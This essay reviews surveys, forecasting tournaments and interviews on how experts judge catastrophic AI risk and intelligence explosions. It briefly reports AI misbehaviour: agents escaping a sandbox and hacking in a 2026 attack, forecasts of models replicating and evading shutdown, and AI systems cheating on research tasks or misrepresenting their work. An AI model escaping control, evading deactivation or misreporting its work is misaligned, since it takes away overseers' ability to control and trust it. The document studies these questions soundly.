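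The survey is decent evidence that a fair number of experts combine opinions from the two clusters. It doesn't show how many of them fear jailbreaks more than superintelligence, because Field didn't ask about jailbreaks.

Field did ask an open question about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and a few of the answers put present harms first. One respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought the mistake was to blame a rogue AI instead of slow damage to society from things like fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A third doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI, but was sure that people could use them where they don't belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. This answer is close to the mixed view, except that the present danger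 is unreliability rather than jailbreaks. Field selected the ten answers he printed, so they can't show how common these opinions are.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which 3% named existential risk. Deliberate use of AI for harm came up in 10.6% of the written answers, and incorrect or inappropriate use in another 9.9%. One respondent was worried about how people use far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI".

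When researchers could name only one worry, they named the unreliability of current models about as often as the control of future ones, and both much less often than misuse. Only 4% of the answers were about AI's performance, which includes false statements and other limits in accuracy, and another 4% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

Neither study grouped its respondents by their whole pattern of answers, which is necessary to count people with mixed opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao and colleagues, that did this for 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. This is a different mixture from the one that matters here, because someone can see both without finding present systems more worrying than future ones. But the result suggests that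 a single scale from optimist to pessimist describes many researchers poorly.

### Whether sceptics are just unfamiliar with the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research on it than from disagreeing with its premises. This seems plausible. He quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software, where a developer isn't automatically a security expert.

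A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests) or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence.

Field's abstract exaggerates the last of these gaps. It gives 21% as the share of experts who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had come across the term. Respondents had similar gaps outside safety research. About four in ten were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, two established ideas in machine learning.

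Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity predicts only about 5% of the variation in agreement (the square of the correlation). The estimate is imprecise because there were only around a hundred respondents, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4.

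Some of the relationship may come from the handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms because they work on the subject and may have been worried for the same reason. In the widest gap Field found, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But the familiar group contained only about 20 to 25 people and probably included the safety researchers. The averages in the table imply that there were seven safety researchers and that none agreed with the statement. Without them, the 15% rises to a little over 20%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance in groups this small.

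The figures for instrumental convergence itself are weaker. Of the people who knew the idea, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. In a group of about 20, that difference is two or three people.

Even a strong correlation couldn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read about it. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A sceptic could argue from this that fear of AI comes from not understanding how it works. Field attributes the gap to concerned people thinking more about future systems than about present failures. That may well be right, but sceptics may similarly have neglected safety research because they work on present systems.

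People can also reach the conclusion without knowing the name of the argument for it. Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though 63% knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence. In Gates's interviews, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument about AI failing to do what its designers intended.

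### The reading experiment

If sceptics are calm because they lack knowledge, giving them the arguments should change some minds. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random, then asking about the nine statements again. One was by Stuart Russell, on the difficulty of giving AI the right aims. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about powerful technologies in general. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use of AI. The article doesn't mention AGI or extinction.

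People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts differed little in their effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field sees this as a sign that the two views are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs. But the result is hard to reconcile with his other explanation, that sceptics mainly lack information, because some information should then have helped. The experiment is too small to rule out that it did. The 87 participants were spread over four texts, so each text had about 22 readers and only a large effect would have been visible. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is little time to learn much.

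Longer contact, such as a conversation, may change beliefs more than a printed passage does, because a sceptic can raise an objection and hear an answer. *Interviews* reports that when Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, they were reporting on themselves to the project that had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group.

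Some of Field's readers understood the argument and thought it was bad, so more reading of the same kind wouldn't remove their objections. One complained that the text extrapolated a trend line, and said the same logic would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. Another compared the argument to earlier predictions that computers would match human intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

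A better-supported explanation for why many researchers are calm is that they don't expect AGI, or at least not from current methods. In Field's table, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, while academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Similarly, most of Gates's interviewees who accepted the arguments about danger thought AGI would arrive one day. But many who expected AGI rejected the arguments, so expecting it doesn't seem to be enough to make someone worry.

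O'Donovan and colleagues found the same link in their larger sample. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Like Field's results, these are correlations and can't show what causes what. But they fit a kind of sceptic his explanation leaves out, a researcher who understands instrumental convergence well but doesn't worry about it because she doesn't think anyone is close to building the kind of system it applies to.

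## Forecasters who argued for weeks and still disagreed

Field's readers spent only a few minutes with a text, but in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave people with opposing views two months to persuade each other. Their views hardly changed. Their forecasts are more than three years old and describe opinion just after GPT-4 came out, but the reasons they kept disagreeing are still useful.

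The project grew out of a 2022 tournament. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Institute, 169 people spent four months forecasting risks to humanity, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people whose earlier predictions had been among the most accurate in forecasting contests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with the specialists' 3% mentioned in the first section, and that neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, while others thought the experts talked too much to people who agreed with them.

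### Eight weeks of argument

For the 2023 project the Institute recruited eleven "sceptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction below 1% and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom the Institute expected to put the chance above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two groups therefore represent the ends of the range, and someone close to the median AI researcher would have fitted neither.

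The sceptics began by reading the case for concern. Participants then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

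| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the concerned group at all. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously that spring, so the debate itself probably changed forecasts even less than the table suggests.

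### How to measure a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. An event that would alarm everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen, so they ranked questions by "value of information", which is how much a person expects her forecast to change once she knows the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

Suppose Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. (These numbers are consistent, because 35% of 28 plus 65% of 15.7 is 20.)

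Subtraction is a bad way to measure the size of these changes. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk, while a move from 15% to 18% matters much less. Rosenberg and colleagues instead used a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q*, it is:

D = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 for Alice's rise to 28% and 0.0027 for her fall to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of about 0.0045. An oracle that told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the question is worth about 2% as much. Even the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group scored only about this high.

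A second measure, "value of discrimination", is how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

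Even so, it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. No crux explained most of the disagreement. Most of the expected narrowing would come from the event not happening, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the event did happen, but the median sceptic gave that only a 1% chance.

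### The questions that mattered to each group

The table shows how likely each group thought some of the events were, and what its forecast of catastrophe would be if they happened. The groups' starting forecasts were 0.1% and 25%. All figures are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
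| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
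| A language model never describes violence, whatever the input | 5% | 0.10% | 10% | 8% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became calmer, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% and the median sceptic's wouldn't move. Finding out whether this happens would be expected to widen the gap for a typical pair by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't become calmer, and that would leave the concerned group more worried than before.

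The last row is the closest the project came to covering jailbreaks. To count, the model would have to stay useful and resist deliberate attacks, and there would have to be solid theoretical reasons to expect that it always would. In effect, nobody could jailbreak it on the subject of violence. Several concerned participants said such a model would be good news mainly because building it would require a much deeper understanding of how language models work. The median sceptic thought fixing this kind of jailbreak would have no bearing on extinction. People with the mixed view separate the two problems in much the same way.

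These figures are rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. One question they answered twice was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below where the group started. One concerned participant said 90% and another 6%.

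### Explanations that did not hold up

The two groups seem to have understood each other's views and still disagreed. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps and that killing everyone would be hard. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved and that competition would make companies careless.

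Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one place and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still complained that the other group had misread them, and a person can summarise an argument without having thought hard about whether it is true. But the result counts against Field's suggestion that sceptics mainly lack information, since these sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and their median ended at 0.12%.

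Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The groups disagreed about many events before 2030, but learning how any one of them turned out would barely narrow the gap. The Institute didn't ask about the combined effect of several surprises, which could be larger.

Agreeing on a forecast may not help if people disagree about what the outcome would mean. The median concerned participant saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic saw a 2% chance. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

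### Where the groups came closer

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. The Institute's sceptics were calm even though they expected something close to AGI, whereas the sceptics in Field's survey often seemed calm because they didn't expect AGI.

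Their forecasts were also closer when the Institute asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these harms first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

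The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. In the last row, the sceptics saw about a 30% chance of serious harm and the concerned group about 40%. They differed mainly on when they expected it. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

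Some concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up its own development, a possibility METR (2025) and the Institute later explored in a small pilot survey. The sceptics expected a long gap between AI that is good at most mental work and AI that can run the world. They thought robots might lag behind, some important tasks might still need people, and governments or costs might keep the most powerful systems out of use. Some also thought AI would remain more like a tool than an agent, which is close to Field's tool view.

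Agreement about the year 3000 is weak evidence of what will happen, because nobody has shown that they can forecast questions like these even a few decades ahead. But it does show that many of the sceptics were seriously concerned about AI. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics' median for that disaster by 2100 was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

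The gap also depended on whether AI or people would cause the harm. For extinction that AI causes intentionally by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%, which is 600 times as high. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, about 17 times apart. For a large fall in human wellbeing through misuse, the sceptics gave the higher estimate, 4% compared with 2%.

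### What has to go wrong, or right

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments rarely predict events correctly. The concerned group thought past trends were a poor guide to something so new. Their starting point was that many species disappeared after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

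One concerned participant noticed that the two groups calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities. Five steps with a 25% chance each, for example, give a risk of about 0.1%. Concerned participants listed what must go right for humanity to survive. If survival depends on three things and each has a 93% chance, the risk of extinction is about 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they match the groups' medians, and no single step looks unreasonable.

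Both methods can mislead. Multiplying 25% by itself five times assumes that the steps are independent. But if companies fail to control a powerful AI, they may well fail to stop it later for the same reason, which makes the later steps more likely. A list of things that must go right may include some that aren't necessary, because people could recover if one of them failed. Neither group could work out which list to start from by learning more facts about current AI.

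### Which cruxes have resolved since 2023

Most of the cruxes have a 2030 deadline, so for now only an early "yes" could settle one of them. None of the strongest cruxes has clearly resolved. METR's question resolves as "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sandbox escape that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 isn't enough to show all three.

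The attack comes closer to settling a different question, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The system must have cost at least $10 million, and hacking is one of the qualifying behaviours. It is debatable whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system they run on. The sceptics had given this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. Even a clear "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

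On another question, the sceptics gave a 19% chance that AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030, and the concerned group gave 33%. In February 2026 the Institute published a survey on when AI would overtake superforecasters. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.

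AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which settled a question from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups' estimates were far too low, though the experts were closer.

### What the expert panel thought in 2026

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single expert's best guess can make her sound surer than she is.

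In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

AI meets the definition only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. The 2050 date is a median that assumes AGI arrives this century, which the panel's experts thought 80% likely. They therefore saw roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

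In 2022, superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, while domain experts gave 46%, although only five of them answered. The definitions and the people have changed since, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do. This doesn't necessarily mean the two groups will agree more about risk. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group agreed about powerful AI by 2100, but their forecasts of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100.

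The panel's dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are easier than whole occupations, so this doesn't show how far to move the dates. Another of the panel's questions may have pushed answers the opposite way. According to a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the baseline scenario in that question was already more optimistic about AI than the panellists would have been.

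### What an outsider can infer from the disagreement

Philosophers discuss a simpler version of this problem, in which two equally informed and capable people reach different answers. Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that each should move towards the other's answer. In Christensen's example, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any reason, apart from her own sum, to think the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in her answer.

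If the 2023 participants were equals in this sense, they should have changed their views a lot. But they didn't see each other as equals, as the sceptics' indifference to the alignment researchers shows. Elga expected this in complicated disputes, because people who disagree about one question often disagree about many related ones, which gives each of them grounds to doubt the other's judgement on the whole subject. Christensen answers that we should judge someone's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. By that standard, a concerned participant can't dismiss a superforecaster just because she finds his view of AI naive.

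Thomas Kelly replies that the right response depends on the evidence. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has better support for her answer and shouldn't have to change it as much. Similarly, if the arguments for AI risk are sound, the sceptics in 2023 should have revised their forecasts further than the worried forecasters. This seems right, but it's hard to apply, because people who have made a mistake usually feel as sure of their answers as people who haven't. It's even harder for an outsider, who can't check the arguments well enough to know which side made the mistake.

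Alvin Goldman suggested that an outsider look at how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree with them, what their qualifications are, whether they have interests or biases, and how accurate they have been before.

Several of these tests don't clearly favor either group. Both groups understood the objections to their views and had relevant qualifications, though the superforecasters were qualified in prediction and most of the concerned group in AI. Many of the concerned group worked on AI safety, so they had a professional interest in the risk being real. Counting the experts on each side is also less useful than it seems. As Goldman points out, extra experts add little if they all got their opinion from the same source, and the concerned group came partly from one community, while superforecasters share methods.

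Track records should be the best test for an outsider who can't follow the arguments, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Superforecasters have earned theirs mostly on political questions that resolve within about two years. The Olympiad result favours the experts, but it covers only one question about what AI can do, and an expert who was right about that could still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

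### Averaging 20% and 0.1%

An outsider who can't choose between the groups might average their forecasts. The concerned group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was close to 0.1%, so the ordinary average is about 10%. That is half the concerned group's forecast and about 100 times the sceptics'.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 (one to four), and 0.1% is odds of about 0.001. Their geometric mean is the square root of 0.25 × 0.001, or about 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

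The ordinary average makes sense if we think each group has an even chance of being right. Half of 20% is 10%, and the sceptics' 0.1% adds almost nothing, so the result would barely change if they said one in a billion instead. The geometric mean is more sensitive to small probabilities. Also, if new evidence doubles both groups' odds, the combined odds double too, so we get the same answer whether we average before or after taking the evidence into account.

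One extreme forecast can overwhelm the rest when forecasts are combined using the geometric mean of the odds. One sceptic in the project started at 0.0000001%. Combining that with a forecast of 20% gives about 0.0016% by this method, compared with 10% by the ordinary average. Few people can intuitively tell one in a million from one in a billion, so it seems unwise to let that difference determine the result.

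The Institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so neither 10% nor 1.6% is an estimate of what experts in general believe. If it had invited sceptics whose estimate was 1% instead of 0.1%, the same formula would have given about 5%.

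## Interviews with 25 researchers about AI that improves AI

Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project expected human-level AI to speed up its own development. Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on this idea, so someone who rejects it has much less reason to think superintelligence is close.

### From Good's machine to automated research

I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, and so on. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

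"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's argument shows that such a machine could make improvements, but not how large they would be or how long each would take. If every new design were harder to find than the last, the gains could shrink until progress almost stopped.

The modern version of the argument assumes a less capable machine, one that can do the job of an AI researcher at a reasonable cost. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI gives companies a larger and faster research workforce, because they can run many copies of an AI researcher, and that workforce produces better AI. The paper focuses on software (data, code and training methods) because a company can use better software almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

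AI could provide a very large research workforce. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, in a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and 20 million researchers would duplicate much of each other's work.

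### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and a company has a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. If *r* is above 1, the extra effort more than doubles software quality again, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

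Chan and colleagues write this as an equation for software quality *A* and research effort *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. With full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

The table shows how many months each doubling would take. It starts from 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to halve the computing power needed to train a model. The first column uses Chan and colleagues' values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and the last uses 0.75 and 1.

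| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 89 |

When *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what once took a year takes about five weeks. When *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and nine doublings take almost seven and a half years.

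The best available estimates of *r*, which Chan and colleagues take from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1. In one of those it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips quickly, so some of the progress counted as the result of research may have come from computing power. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so the true value could be higher.

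The trend in the first column also can't continue forever. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many would finish within about 19 months. Ord shows that this would require the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. That can't happen if designing, training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks. He thinks growth would probably speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

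### Who the 25 researchers were

Field followed his survey of 111 experts with interviews about AI that improves AI, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and his coauthors invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics like automated AI research and intelligence explosions, and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts and participants' recommendations. Some of the contacts were from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in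 industry or at nonprofits. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, although Field and colleagues describe the group as leading researchers.

Field identified the main themes in the transcripts on his own. For four of the questions, including how serious a risk automated AI research is, Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and sorted the participants into categories. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way, so the counts are approximate.

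### A risk that makes other risks worse

Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The share would probably be lower among AI researchers in general. Many participants already worked on related subjects, and the interviewer asked about risk only after a long discussion of how AI might improve itself. The definition of automated AI research was also broad, covering any AI that contributes meaningfully to building leading models, even if it doesn't replace any researchers.

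In the large surveys, researchers were more often concerned about misuse than about loss of control. The interviews are compatible with this because in 18 of them automated research came up as a "meta risk" that makes other risks worse, rather than as a separate danger that competes with misuse. A researcher at a nonprofit said it "just speeds up other threat models".

Participants in 17 interviews worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. Concentration of power came up in six interviews, and the loss of jobs or human relevance also came up in six. The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, which seems inconsistent with these counts.

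A person can therefore fear automated research mainly because she fears misuse. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If AI research sped up, terrorists could have access to a dangerous model before hospitals were ready for the viruses it could help make, even if nobody had lost control of an AI system.

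### Why most of them doubted an explosion

Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty ranked automated research among the most severe risks, so at least 11 of them must also have expressed such doubts (16 + 20 − 25).

Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Researchers have to test their ideas, mostly by training models on expensive chips. A million AI systems doing research on the chips that a thousand people use now would spend most of their time waiting. Some participants saw this as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more computing capacity, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

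Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and both optimists and sceptics often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. The student said that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. Two other participants thought judging ideas was the difficult part, since AI can already produce plenty of them.

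Data came up as a limit in five interviews. A scientist at a leading company saw no other obvious limit, but thought data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Another company scientist thought AI was already contributing to AI research and that its contribution would grow gradually. This person objected to the picture in which nothing happens until someone suddenly gets self-improvement to work.

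Some of the optimists expected a threshold. One company scientist thought that a model must be able to judge its own answers before it can improve itself, and that models had only recently gained this ability. The scientist expected that once models could judge their answers well, human time would no longer limit progress.

### The divide between companies and universities

Most of the company researchers thought small improvements would lead from coding assistants to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

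Participants explained this in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched progress up close. One who had since left recalled arguments from years earlier that AI would stall, and said "they just turned out to be false". A PhD student said that academics who talk about intelligence explosions risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for companies, and that companies have investors to impress.

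All of these could produce the same divide, and interviews with seven company researchers and nine academics can't show how much each contributes. It would help to know whether researchers change their minds after they move from a university to a company. If most were already convinced when they moved, what they see inside the company explains little of the divide.

The divide may vary by country. A professor from China said that people there mostly don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. The divide may also have narrowed since the interviews. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and university professors such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The professors joined the paper because they take the idea seriously, so they aren't typical academics. But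 a PhD student who raises the subject now can cite some of the most respected people in the field.

### How much AI research AI was doing by autumn 2026

Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research to themselves. Outsiders would then be slow to notice an acceleration in AI progress, and much of the newer evidence comes from the companies.

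Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development its models complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

These numbers measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster progress becomes. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, and people did the other 74% at their old speed. The job would take 74% as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI had taken over only work that nobody was waiting for, progress might not be any faster. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are useful, and no outsider has published a comparable measurement.

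Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides building a model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Fifteen of the interviewees made a similar distinction. The evidence is stronger for engineering, but there is now some for research too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

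AI systems still fail at parts of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic staff who used Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

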